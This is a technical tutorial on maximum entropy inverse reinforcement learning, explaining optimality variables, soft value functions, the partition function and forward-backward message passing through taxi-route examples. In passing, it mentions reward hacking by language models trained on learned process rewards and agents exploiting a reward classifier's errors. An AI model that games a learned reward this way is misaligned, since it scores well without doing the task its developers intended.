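# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as learning optimality likelihoods in a graphical model

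## What is the graphical model, and what is an optimality variable?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a given reward function, which scores actions in situations, and searches for behaviour that scores well. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a version of IRL that treats behaviour as random, with the probability of a course of action growing exponentially with its total reward.

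Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning can also be described with a graphical model in which every time step has a yes-or-no variable, called the optimality variable. The probability that this variable is "yes" is the exponential of the reward, so the reward is the logarithm of that probability. The recorded behaviour is treated as behaviour for which every optimality variable was "yes", and learning the reward means fitting the probability to this data.

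### The task and its inverse

A taxi driver has to take a passenger from a station to a hotel. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this task with states s (where the taxi is), actions a (which road to take next), and a reward r(s, a). It also gives the probability p(s_1) of each starting state and the dynamics p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. On a road map the dynamics are deterministic, because the chosen road determines where the taxi arrives, but a ferry that sometimes fails to sail would make them random. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. Following a policy for T steps produces a trajectory τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_T, a_T), whose total reward R(τ) is the sum of the rewards at each step. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the agent whose reward is unknown.

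*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) also includes in the definition a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards. With a fixed number of steps, the totals are finite even without a discount. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) recovers the discount by giving every action a probability 1 − γ of sending the process into an absorbing state, which it never leaves.

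Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), motivate the inverse problem with the example of driving. An expert can show how to drive, but hardly anyone can write down exactly how a driver weighs the different things they care about.

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats this ambiguity as a key issue. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every route optimal, including the observed one. Gleave and Toyer note that some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes the optimal policy. Other differences between reward functions do change it, though perhaps only in states that no demonstration visits, such as the airport road for a driver who never goes to the airport.

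### Matching features with maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues modeled the reward as a weighted sum of features, r_φ(s, a) = φ·f(s, a), where the features f(s, a) are measurable properties of a state and action. Their data were GPS traces of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a map of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features included miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. Abbeel and Ng had shown that if a learner's trajectories have the same expected feature totals as the demonstrations, they also have the same expected reward for any weights φ, because the reward is linear in the features.

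Matching feature totals does not determine a single behaviour, though. Suppose two routes have identical features and the drivers always took the first. A model matches the totals whether it always takes the first route, always takes the second, or tosses a coin to choose. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, among all distributions that satisfy the constraints, the one with the highest entropy, −Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ), which is the most spread out. Here, that distribution gives the two routes equal probability because their features are identical.

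The exponential form follows from a short calculation. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each feature constraint, collect the multipliers in a vector φ, and set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero. The result is log P(τ) = φ·f(τ) + constant, where f(τ) is the feature total of the trajectory. For deterministic dynamics, therefore,

P(τ) = exp(R_φ(τ)) / Z(φ).

The partition function Z(φ) is the sum of exp(R_φ(τ)) over all feasible trajectories, weighted equally here, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The multipliers now serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72.

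On withheld taxi trips, the route this model rated most probable shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7 percent for the best competing learned model and 72.4 percent for the fastest route by expected travel time. The lead over the best competing model is statistically significant but small. The advantage was clearer in the average log probability given to the drivers' actual routes, which was −6.85 for this model and −7.91 for the only competing model that could assign probabilities.

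### The factors of the model

The optimality variable comes in when we try to build the same distribution from step-by-step probabilities. A directed graphical model specifies which variables each random variable depends on directly, and multiplies together one conditional probability per variable. For a taxi trip, the factors follow the order of the drive. The initial-state factor p(s_1) places the taxi at the station. The action prior p(a_t | s_t) gives the probability of taking each road, regardless of whether it is a good one. It is usually uniform, as if the driver rolled a die at each junction. The dynamics p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) give the probability of where the taxi ends up next. Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018), in *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write the action prior as a separate factor, whereas Levine leaves it out of the diagram and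 treats it as a constant.

The remaining factor carries the reward. Each time step has a binary variable O_t, which depends only on the state and action of that step, and its optimality likelihood is

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r_φ(s_t, a_t)).

Levine admits that this may at first look like an arbitrary choice. The case for it lies in what happens when the factors multiply. Conditioning on O_t = 1 at every step gives

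p(τ | O_{1:T} = 1) ∝ p(s_1) ∏_t p(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) exp(r_φ(s_t, a_t)) = p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)),

where p(τ) is the prior probability of the trajectory, before any conditioning. The exponential turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities. Researchers who move between optimisation and inference make this translation routinely: *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning* describes the identification of cost with negative log probability as the typical one. If every feasible trajectory has the same prior probability, p(τ) drops out and the maximum entropy distribution of 2008 remains.

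We can simulate the conditioning by generating random trips and discarding some of them. Suppose the driver can leave the station by the river road (reward −1) or the hill road (−2). The river road ends at a junction where a quiet street (−1) and a market street (−3) both lead to the hotel. The hill road ends at a junction with two side streets to the hotel, each with reward −1. If 10,000 taxis choose at random at the station and again at the next junction, about 2,500 take each route. After every step, we toss a coin that lands heads with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step, and discard the trip if the coin lands tails. The remaining trips follow the conditioned distribution.

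| Route | Total reward | Chance of two heads | Survivors out of 2,500 | Share of all survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road, quiet street | −2 | 0.135 | 338 | 53.4% |
| River road, market street | −4 | 0.018 | 46 | 7.2% |
| Hill road, first side street | −3 | 0.050 | 124 | 19.7% |
| Hill road, second side street | −3 | 0.050 | 124 | 19.7% |

About 633 of the 10,000 trips remain. That fraction, 0.063, is the probability that undirected driving would be optimal throughout, and it equals Z(φ) if the sum weights each trajectory by its prior probability.

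O_t = 1 is an event that higher reward makes more likely, and we define it only so that we can condition on it. The word "optimal" is a little misleading, because O_t = 1 does not mean that the driver took the best action. The first route in the table is the best one available, yet each of its steps gets heads only 37 percent of the time.

The graphical model reproduces the 2008 maximum entropy distribution exactly only when all feasible trajectories have equal prior probability, which a uniform action prior does not always ensure. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, where one route splits off at A and the other two share their first stretch. The maximum entropy distribution gives each route a third. The models they criticize assign probabilities one junction at a time, so they give the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each.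 A uniform action prior has the same effect, because a driver who picks each available road with equal probability takes the routes with these same probabilities, and equal rewards leave them unchanged. Trajectories have equal prior probability when, for instance, every state offers the same number of actions and every trajectory has the same number of steps. Levine's fixed action set and horizon guarantee this when the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed. On a real road map, one can cancel the prior by adding the logarithm of the number of available roads to the reward at each junction. Levine notes more generally that the reward can absorb any non-uniform action prior.

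### Backward messages and soft values

Listing every trajectory is hopeless on a real map, because their number grows exponentially with T. The chain structure of the model offers a shortcut. Define the backward message β_t(s, a) as the probability that all steps from t to T are optimal, given that the agent is in state s at time t and takes action a. Define β_t(s) as the same probability given the state alone. At the last step only one coin remains to toss, so β_T(s, a) = exp(r_φ(s, a)). For earlier steps, the present coin must land heads and so must all the later ones:

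β_t(s, a) = exp(r_φ(s, a)) Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) β_{t+1}(s').

Averaging over the action prior gives the message for the state, β_t(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) β_t(s, a). One sweep from T back to 1 yields them all, and Bayes' rule turns them into a policy:

p(a_t = a | s_t = s, O_{1:T} = 1) = p(a | s) β_t(s, a) / β_t(s).

The right-hand side does not include optimality at earlier steps because, given the current state, the action does not depend on the past.

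In the taxi example, the message at the end of the river road is 0.209, which is the average of exp(−1) and exp(−3). The message at the end of the hill road is 0.368. Multiplying each by the optimality likelihood of the first step gives 0.077 for the river road and 0.050 for the hill road. A driver conditioned on optimality therefore takes the river road about 61 percent of the time, which matches the first two rows of the table.

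The logarithms of the messages behave like the value functions of ordinary planning. Write Q_t(s, a) = log β_t(s, a) and V_t(s) = log β_t(s). With deterministic dynamics the recursion becomes Q_t(s, a) = r_φ(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s'), where s' is the state to which the action leads. This is Bellman's equation, the standard rule that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the place it leads to. The difference lies in how V summarises the actions. A conventional planner takes the maximum of Q, whereas here V_t(s) = log Σ_a p(a | s) exp(Q_t(s, a)). For a uniform prior over |A| actions, a standard identity rewrites this as

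V_t(s) = max_π { Σ_a π(a | s) Q_t(s, a) + H(π) } − log |A|,

where H(π) is the entropy of the action probabilities in that state. So V is the value function of a problem that pays a bonus for randomness on top of the reward, hence the name soft value. Levine drops the term log |A|, which shifts V by a fixed amount per remaining step and does not affect the policy.

At both junctions near the hotel, the best onward street has reward −1, so a conventional planner would value the junctions equally. Without the constant, the soft value is −0.87 at the end of the river road and −0.31 at the end of the hill road, because the hill road leads to two good streets and the river road to only one. This bonus shrinks as the differences in reward between streets grow. Levine divides the reward by a temperature α inside the exponential to make the trade-off adjustable. As α approaches zero, the solution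 approaches that of conventional planning.

With random dynamics the recursion for β still holds, but the conditioned policy becomes too optimistic about chance outcomes.

### Positive rewards and the undirected version

A probability cannot exceed one, so exp(r) can serve as the optimality likelihood only if r ≤ 0. Penalties for time and fuel meet this condition, and a step with zero reward is optimal with probability one. A fare of +5 for delivering the passenger would violate the condition, since exp(5) is about 148 and p(O_t = 0 | s, a) would be negative.

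Levine's fix is to subtract the maximum reward from every reward. This divides the weight of every T-step trajectory by the same factor, exp(T·r_max), which normalisation cancels, so the conditioned distribution does not change. The reward must have an upper bound, and all trajectories must have the same length, because subtracting a constant at each step would otherwise make longer trajectories less likely relative to shorter ones. If trips end at different times, the taxi can wait in an absorbing destination state until step T, with the same constant subtracted at each step there.

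The alternative is an undirected graphical model, which does not need a probability at each step. It multiplies non-negative functions, called potentials, and normalises only once, over whole trajectories. Levine replaces the optimality likelihood with a potential that equals exp(r) when O_t = 1. Its value at O_t = 0 does not matter, because every use of the model conditions on O_t = 1. O_t is then unnecessary, so one can delete it and attach exp(r_φ(s, a)) directly to each state and action. This gives the conditional random field in Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already interpreted their model for deterministic dynamics as a chain-shaped field of this kind in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009).

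Inference is the same in both versions. The backward pass in the 2008 paper is the recursion for β without the action prior, except that it computes a partition function for each state and action, while the directed model computes a probability of optimality. Levine therefore treats the choice between the versions as a matter of notation. That is true for computing a policy, but exp(r) is the probability of an event only in the directed version.

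### Who contributed what

According to Levine, the link between control and inference goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how his smoothing algorithm for noisy signals also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with prior distributions and planned by computing their posterior, given that the agent reaches a goal within a specified number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that Attias had to fix the duration in advance and that the most probable action sequence under his method does not necessarily maximise expected reward.

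Toussaint and Storkey's model has a clear forerunner of O_t, a binary variable whose probability of being 1 is the reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory does not sum the rewards. Toussaint and Storkey therefore used the variable only once, at the end of a trajectory of random length, and chose the distribution of lengths so that the probability of a 1 is proportional to the ordinary discounted return. This recovers conventional planning exactly, with no entropy bonus. Making the probability exponential in the reward allows a variable at every step, but it also introduces the entropy bonus.

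Emanuel Todorov's linearly solvable MDPs, also from 2006, correspond to the exponential model with the actions summed out, so that the agent in effect chooses its next state. Hilbert Kappen derived the same solution in continuous time, using diffusion processes. In 2009 Toussaint formulated graphical models that lead indirectly to the same framework. Ziebart started from inverse reinforcement learning, and his thesis extended maximum entropy to settings where information arrives step by step.

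Levine's 2018 tutorial combined these ideas into one model with one notation. It also describes the inverse problem using this model. Control computes a policy from a known likelihood p(O_t = 1 | s, a), whereas IRL learns that likelihood from trajectories in which every O_t equals 1.

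## What does it mean to learn the likelihood of optimality from demonstrations?

In Levine's statement of the inverse problem, the optimality likelihood p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) is unknown, and every O_t in the data equals 1. Learning this likelihood resembles training a classifier to recognise optimal steps using only examples labelled optimal. A classifier that labels every step optimal makes no errors on such data, so choosing the objective takes some care.

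Suppose a driver makes the same trip 100 times, 80 over a bridge and 20 through a tunnel. Each trip is a single decision, and the action prior gives each route probability 1/2. The only unknowns are the optimality likelihoods of the two routes, w_B = exp(r_B) for the bridge and w_T = exp(r_T) for the tunnel.

### Why the joint probability fails

An obvious candidate is the joint probability of everything in the data, the trajectory together with its optimality variables:

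p(τ, O_{1:T} = 1; φ) = p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)).

The prior p(τ) does not depend on φ, so maximising this expression means making the total reward of each demonstration as high as possible. In the directed model no reward can exceed zero, so setting r = 0 everywhere maximises the total for every demonstration. The joint fit therefore gives w_B = w_T = 1. Every possible trajectory is then optimal with probability one, so conditioning on optimality changes nothing and the model predicts that the driver splits the trips evenly. The undirected version has no maximum, because adding a positive constant to the reward always increases the joint potential.

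The same mistake can produce a wrong reward as well as an empty one. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, consider a robot that learns at what angle s to hold a cup, between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical). It has two candidate rewards. The "horizontal" reward is −5(s + 1), highest at s = 0, and the "vertical" reward is −(π/2 − s), highest at s = π/2. Suppose a person demonstrates s = 0. This is the best angle under the horizontal reward, but it scores −5 under that reward and −1.57 under the vertical one. Comparing exp(R) alone therefore favours the vertical reward by about 31 to 1. If we first divide each exp(R) by its integral over all angles, the comparison favours the horizontal reward by about 19 to 1. Dividing by the integral reverses the result because the horizontal reward gives every angle a low score, so the demonstration scores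 well only relative to the other angles.

### The conditional objective

The remedy is to ask how probable the demonstrated trajectory is, given that all its steps are optimal. The model's posterior supplies the answer, p(τ | O_{1:T} = 1; φ) = p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)) / Z(φ). Taking logarithms and averaging over N demonstrations gives

L(φ) = (1/N) Σ_i R_φ(τ_i) − log Z(φ) + constant.

The constant is the average of log p(τ_i), which has no effect on the choice of φ. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same objective by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's trajectory distribution to the model's. The KL divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q) measures how far the distribution Q is from P and is zero only when the two are equal. Because the demonstrator's distribution comes first, the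 divergence is large when the model gives low probability to trajectories the demonstrator often produces.

In the example, the posterior probability of the bridge is w_B / (w_B + w_T). The likelihood of the data is highest when this equals 0.8, so w_B must be four times w_T. Only this ratio affects the fit, so by convention we can set the larger value to 1, the maximum for a probability. The fitted likelihoods are then 1 and 0.25, and Z = (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

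| Fit | Bridge | Tunnel | Z | Mean reward of the demonstrations | Mean reward minus log Z | Predicted share of bridge trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.277 | 0.193 | 80% |

The joint fit has the higher mean reward, and the conditional fit has the better predictions. The tunnel's likelihood of 0.25 differs from its 20 percent share of the trips because the share also depends on the other route.

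Levine writes the objective as the sum of log p(a_t | s_t, O_{1:T} = 1; φ) over all steps of all demonstrations. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state, this per-action objective equals the trajectory form. Each term is log p(a_t | s_t) + r_φ(s_t, a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t), where V_t is the soft value at step t. When we sum the terms over a demonstration, every soft value cancels except the first, which leaves log p(τ) + R_φ(τ) − V_1(s_1), and V_1(s_1) is log Z(φ).

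The two forms differ when the starting state varies. Using a single Z for all trips treats the starting point as further evidence about the reward, as if the driver had chosen to begin in places with good prospects. That makes little sense for a taxi, because the passenger decides where the trip begins. The per-action form avoids this problem by giving each starting state its own normalising constant. Ziebart and colleagues had to do something similar for destinations in the Pittsburgh study. They represented each trip's destination as an absorbing state without further cost, so every trip had a slightly different decision process and its own Z, but all trips shared one set of reward weights. They also compared each recorded route only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes. The fit, on about 1,850 training trips, included a fixed cost equivalent to 1.4 seconds for every road segment,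 which penalises routes with many short roads.

### The gradient and the missing negative examples

To fit φ by gradient ascent we need the derivative of log Z. Differentiating the sum that defines Z gives

∇ log Z(φ) = (1/Z(φ)) Σ_τ p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)) ∇R_φ(τ).

The factor p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)) / Z(φ) is the posterior probability of τ, so the right-hand side is an average of ∇R_φ under the posterior. The gradient of the objective is therefore

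∇L(φ) = E_demonstrations[∇R_φ(τ)] − E_{p(τ | O_{1:T} = 1; φ)}[∇R_φ(τ)].

The first term raises the reward along the demonstrations, and the second lowers it along trajectories that are likely under the current model. For a reward with one free value per state and action, the gradient is the difference between how often each state-action pair occurs in the demonstrations and how often it occurs under the model.

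Starting from zero reward on both routes, the model predicts the bridge half the time, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the bridge and −0.3 for the tunnel. With a step size of 1, the predicted share of bridge trips rises to 65 percent after one step and 71 percent after two. It settles at 80 percent, with rewards of +0.69 for the bridge and −0.69 for the tunnel. Subtracting the larger reward from both gives 0 and −1.39, whose exponentials are 1 and 0.25.

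The second term also makes up for the missing "no" labels. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) discuss training an ordinary classifier on examples of success and using its output as a reward. They object that it is unclear which negative examples to use, and that an agent can learn to exploit the classifier's errors. In the gradient above, the model's own trajectories serve as the negative examples, and they change as the reward improves. Fu and colleagues' algorithm does this explicitly by repeatedly training a classifier to tell the expert's data from samples of the current policy, then updating the policy.

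Fu and colleagues also replace "optimal" with any event whose probability depends on the state and action. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the event happens at every step, and the expert must supply full demonstrations. If the event only has to happen at one specified time, or at least once, the expert can instead supply examples of the desired outcome, such as images of a finished task.

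*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It uses an expert's worked solutions to learn a process reward model, which scores each token of a written solution. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The binary variable o_t equals 1 if the expert's policy, rather than a worse one, chose the token. The objective is again the mean reward minus the logarithm of the partition function. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so *rePIRL* estimates the second term of the gradient from the attempts of a language model trained alongside the reward.

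This method did better than earlier ways of learning such rewards on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, with the small models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. However, the algorithm departs from the objective in two ways. It averages the reward over tokens instead of summing it, to limit reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), and it computes the sampling weights only for attempts whose final answer is wrong. The results therefore support the general approach more than the exact formula.

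### The partition function as a probability

In the directed model, Z(φ) is the probability that every step is optimal before we know anything about the trajectory. The proof takes one line:

p(O_{1:T} = 1; φ) = Σ_τ p(τ) ∏_t p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = Σ_τ p(τ) exp(R_φ(τ)) = Z(φ).

The first equality sums over all trajectories and holds because each O_t depends only on the state and action at step t. The second substitutes the definition of the optimality likelihood. Statisticians call a probability with the unobserved variables summed out a marginal likelihood, so Z(φ) is the marginal likelihood of optimality. It differs from the evidence for the demonstrations, which averages the probability of the recorded data over possible rewards.

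The proof requires that no reward exceeds zero and that the prior probabilities of the trajectories add up to one. Many papers leave out the prior. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, defines Z as the unweighted sum of exp(R) over all trajectories from the starting state. In the two-route example that sum is 1.25, which cannot be a probability. The fitted reward is the same either way, because the two versions of Z differ by a factor of 2 that does not depend on φ. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (2018) keeps the prior and writes Z as the expected value of exp(R), also called "desirability".

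As in the earlier simulation of taxi trips, Z is also an acceptance rate. Of 1,000 undirected trips, about 500 use the bridge and 500 the tunnel. We keep all the bridge trips and a quarter of the tunnel trips, which leaves 625 trips, so Z is 62.5 percent. Of the trips we keep, 80 percent use the bridge. The model treats the driver's record as a random draw from the trips we keep.

We have to subtract log Z because the record contains only accepted trips. We can observe how these trips divide between the routes, but not the acceptance rate. Halving both likelihoods would leave half as many trips, in the same proportions. Raising both to 1, as the joint fit does, would leave all 1,000 trips, and half of them would use the tunnel, contrary to the record. Dividing by Z turns the probability of accepting a trip into its share of the accepted trips.

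Hoegerman and Losey estimate Z similarly, by averaging exp(R) over uniformly sampled trajectories. They also prove that one can ignore Z when it is equal for all candidate rewards. With linear rewards and unit-length weight vectors, Z is equal across rewards if the feature totals of the possible trajectories evenly cover a sphere centred at zero, which they consider hard to achieve in practice. Estimating Z is the main computational difficulty in large problems, as *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) notes.

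### Why learning subtracts a marginal likelihood

People usually fit models with hidden variables by maximising a marginal likelihood. A speech recogniser, for example, may treat the recorded sound as observed and the spoken words as hidden. Training then maximises the probability of the sound, summed over all the words that could have produced it. If we treat O = 1 as observed and the trajectory as hidden in the present model, the same method would maximise Z(φ). The highest possible value of Z(φ) is 1, and a reward of zero everywhere reaches it.

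In inverse reinforcement learning we observe both the trajectory and its optimality, and we want the probability of the first given the second. By the definition of conditional probability,

log p(τ | O_{1:T} = 1; φ) = log p(τ, O_{1:T} = 1; φ) − log p(O_{1:T} = 1; φ).

The conditional objective is thus the failed joint objective minus log Z, the log marginal likelihood of optimality. Lowering the reward equally everywhere does not improve this objective, because it reduces log Z and the mean reward of the demonstrations by the same amount. The objective improves only if the reward falls more on the alternatives than on the demonstrations.

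Levine describes policy search methods that hold the reward fixed and change the policy so that highly rewarded trajectories become more frequent. In the notation used here, they keep exp(R) fixed and adjust p(τ) to increase the marginal likelihood of optimality. Inverse reinforcement learning instead keeps p(τ) fixed and adjusts exp(R), and its objective subtracts log Z.

The effect of subtracting log Z is easiest to see when the demonstrations' reward is fixed. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) assumes a known reward and infers which states or actions are forbidden to the demonstrator. Forbidding a state or action that no demonstration uses leaves the demonstrations' reward unchanged but removes trajectories from Z, which raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most posterior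 probability without excluding a demonstration.

In the earlier example with four routes to the hotel, suppose the driver never takes the hill road. Banning the hill road removes 39.4 percent of the posterior probability and raises the probability of the river road and quiet street from 53.4 to 88.1 percent. Banning one of the side streets at the end of the hill road would remove only 19.7 percent. The method depends on every demonstration obeying the constraints, because a single trip over the hill road would rule out the ban.

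### Concavity and the link to feature matching

When the reward is linear in φ, the conditional objective is concave, so it has no local peaks below the highest one. The objective is the mean reward of the demonstrations, which is linear in φ, minus log Z. The second derivatives of log Z are the covariances of the feature totals under the posterior. Since no weighted combination of features can have negative variance, log Z is convex, and subtracting it gives a concave function. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the equivalent result for the loss, which is the negative of the objective: it is convex whenever trajectory reward is linear in the parameters. The result also covers a table with a separate reward for each state and action, but not a neural network, where gradient ascent on the weights can stop at a point that is not the best.

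At the maximum the gradient is zero, so for a linear reward the average feature totals of the demonstrations equal those of the model. This is the constraint that the maximum entropy derivation started from. Ziebart and colleagues point out that maximising entropy under this constraint amounts to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under the exponential model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects the method to economists' models of choice, makes the same point for the causal version.

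The two problems are duals, meaning that the multipliers of one are the unknowns of the other. Let f̄ be the average feature total of the demonstrations. Among all distributions P over trajectories whose expected features equal f̄, we look for the one with the smallest divergence D(P‖p) from the prior p(τ). With a multiplier φ for each feature, the quantity to minimise is

D(P‖p) − φ·(E_P[f(τ)] − f̄).

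For a given φ, the minimising distribution is the model's posterior, P(τ) = p(τ) exp(φ·f(τ)) / Z(φ). Substituting it back gives φ·f̄ − log Z(φ), which is the conditional objective without its constant. Maximising this expression over the multipliers φ is therefore the same as fitting the reward by maximum likelihood, and its maximum is the smallest possible divergence. In the table above, 0.193 is the divergence of an 80–20 split from the prior's 50–50 split.

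*On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) shows that minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising entropy when the prior is uniform, because the divergence is then the entropy of the uniform distribution minus the entropy of P. With any other prior, the solution is the distribution that diverges least from that prior while matching the features.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a derivation of this kind to repair a gap in the 2008 paper. For random dynamics, Ziebart and colleagues had obtained their formula by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for all random outcomes. Snoswell and colleagues instead minimise the divergence from a reference q(τ), which is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the transition probabilities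 along the trajectory. This adds only the term log q(τ) to the earlier Lagrange calculation and gives the 2008 formula without either assumption. The formula is therefore justified as the solution of a well-defined problem. That may not be the right problem when outcomes are random, because the minimisation can change the probabilities of chance events as well as actions.

Snoswell and colleagues' reference q contains no action prior, so its values do not add up to one. In the two-route example, q is 1 for each route. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method from 2011, includes a baseline policy in the reference, which plays the same role as the action prior in the graphical model. Snoswell and colleagues show that their version coincides with a uniform baseline policy when all trajectories have the same length. With unequal lengths the two differ, because a uniform policy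 over |A| actions divides a trajectory's prior probability by |A| at every further step, while q has no such factor.

### When the fit has no finite or unique answer

If the driver had taken the bridge on all 100 trips, lowering the tunnel's reward would always increase the objective, so no finite reward would maximize it. *Tensor network representations of discrete maximum entropy distributions via mean polytopes* (2026) gives the general result that an exponential solution with finite weights exists exactly when the required feature averages lie in the relative interior of the set of averages that some distribution can produce. When the driver never uses the tunnel, the average lies on the edge of that set.

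Small samples easily produce such cases because a rare choice may not appear in them. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that suggests a remedy, which is to require the model to match each feature average only to within a margin of error. This adds a penalty to the dual objective proportional to the absolute size of each weight. The penalty keeps the weights finite and is stronger for features whose averages are more uncertain. They add that the error bound for the averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, provided the features are bounded.

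Even when a finite solution exists, the reward may not be unique. *From Physics to Statistics* (2026) proves that only one distribution maximises entropy relative to a given reference under the feature constraints. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the reward parameters are also unique, which is true only if no weighted combination of the features has the same total on every trajectory. For example, if the bridge and the tunnel have separate rewards, adding 1 to both changes neither the posterior nor the objective.

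## How is the marginal likelihood of optimality computed?

Each step of gradient ascent on the conditional objective needs the derivative of log Z(φ), where Z(φ) is a sum over all trajectories. With |A| actions in every state and deterministic dynamics, there are |A|^T trajectories from a given starting state. On a grid of 16 squares with four possible moves, that is about 1.1 trillion trajectories of 20 steps, and random transitions would add more. Because the model has a chain structure, the sum can be computed with roughly 20,000 multiplications.

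### Forward and backward messages

Two trips that reach the same junction at the same time have the same possible futures. We can therefore add up the pasts that lead to each junction, add up the futures that leave it, and multiply the two totals. The backward message β_t(s) already covers the futures. With β_{T+1}(s) = 1, its recursion in terms of states alone is

β_t(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) exp(r_φ(s, a)) Σ_{s'} p(s' | s, a) β_{t+1}(s').

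A forward message α_t(s) covers the pasts. It is the probability that undirected behaviour is optimal at every step before t and is in state s at time t. It starts from α_1(s) = p(s_1 = s) and moves forward in time:

α_{t+1}(s') = Σ_s Σ_a α_t(s) p(a | s) exp(r_φ(s, a)) p(s' | s, a).

The product α_t(s) β_t(s) is the total weight of all trajectories that pass through s at time t. Every trajectory is in exactly one state at time t, so

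Z(φ) = Σ_s α_t(s) β_t(s), for any t from 1 to T + 1.

At t = 1 this is the average of β_1(s) over starting states, so the backward pass alone is enough to compute Z. The gradient also needs the marginals, which are the posterior probabilities of each state and action at each time:

p(s_t = s, a_t = a | O_{1:T} = 1) = α_t(s) p(a | s) β_t(s, a) / Z(φ).

Because the total reward is a sum over steps, the gradient of the objective becomes

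∇L(φ) = E_demonstrations[∇R_φ(τ)] − Σ_t Σ_{s,a} p(s_t = s, a_t = a | O_{1:T} = 1) ∇r_φ(s, a).

In the example with four routes to a hotel, the forward message is 0.184 at the end of the river road and 0.068 at the end of the hill road. Multiplying these by the backward messages, 0.209 and 0.368 respectively, gives 0.038 and 0.025. Their sum is 0.063, the same Z that the simulation of 10,000 taxis produced. For the quiet street, the marginal is 0.184 × 1/2 × 0.368 / 0.0633, or 53.4 percent, as before.

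One sweep visits every combination of state, action and next state at every step, so its running time grows as |S|²|A|T. Programs usually store the logarithms of the messages because the messages become too small to represent. For example, a trip of 2,000 steps with reward −1 per step has weight exp(−2000), far below the smallest positive number in standard computer arithmetic.

### Trajectories of different lengths

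Demonstrations usually differ in length, so Snoswell and colleagues sum over all trajectories of up to L steps, where L is the length of the longest demonstration. The forward messages change little. Those for length l count the trajectories that end at that length, and Z is their sum over all lengths. The backward messages take more computation because the algorithm runs a separate backward pass for each possible length. The total running time is O(|S|²|A|L²).

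Padding every trajectory to length L removes one factor of L from the running time. Every state gets a "stop" action with zero reward, which leads to a new absorbing state. There, staying has zero reward and every other action has a reward of minus infinity. Each original trajectory has exactly one padded version of length L, and the two have the same weight because exp(0) = 1. Z and the learned reward are therefore unchanged, but one backward pass is now enough, and the running time falls to O(|S|²|A|L).

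To measure how much padding speeds up learning, Snoswell and colleagues generated random versions of FrozenLake, a small grid game with slippery ice, and learned a reward from 10 paths in each. They repeated every run 30 times on a laptop. Padding made learning about 10 times faster on a 4 by 4 grid and about 100 times faster on an 8 by 8 grid.

### Where the earlier algorithms are inexact

Snoswell and colleagues also prove that Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision do not always compute the correct marginals for their model. Both algorithms run a backward pass to obtain action probabilities, then simulate forwards from the true starting distribution using these probabilities and the true dynamics.

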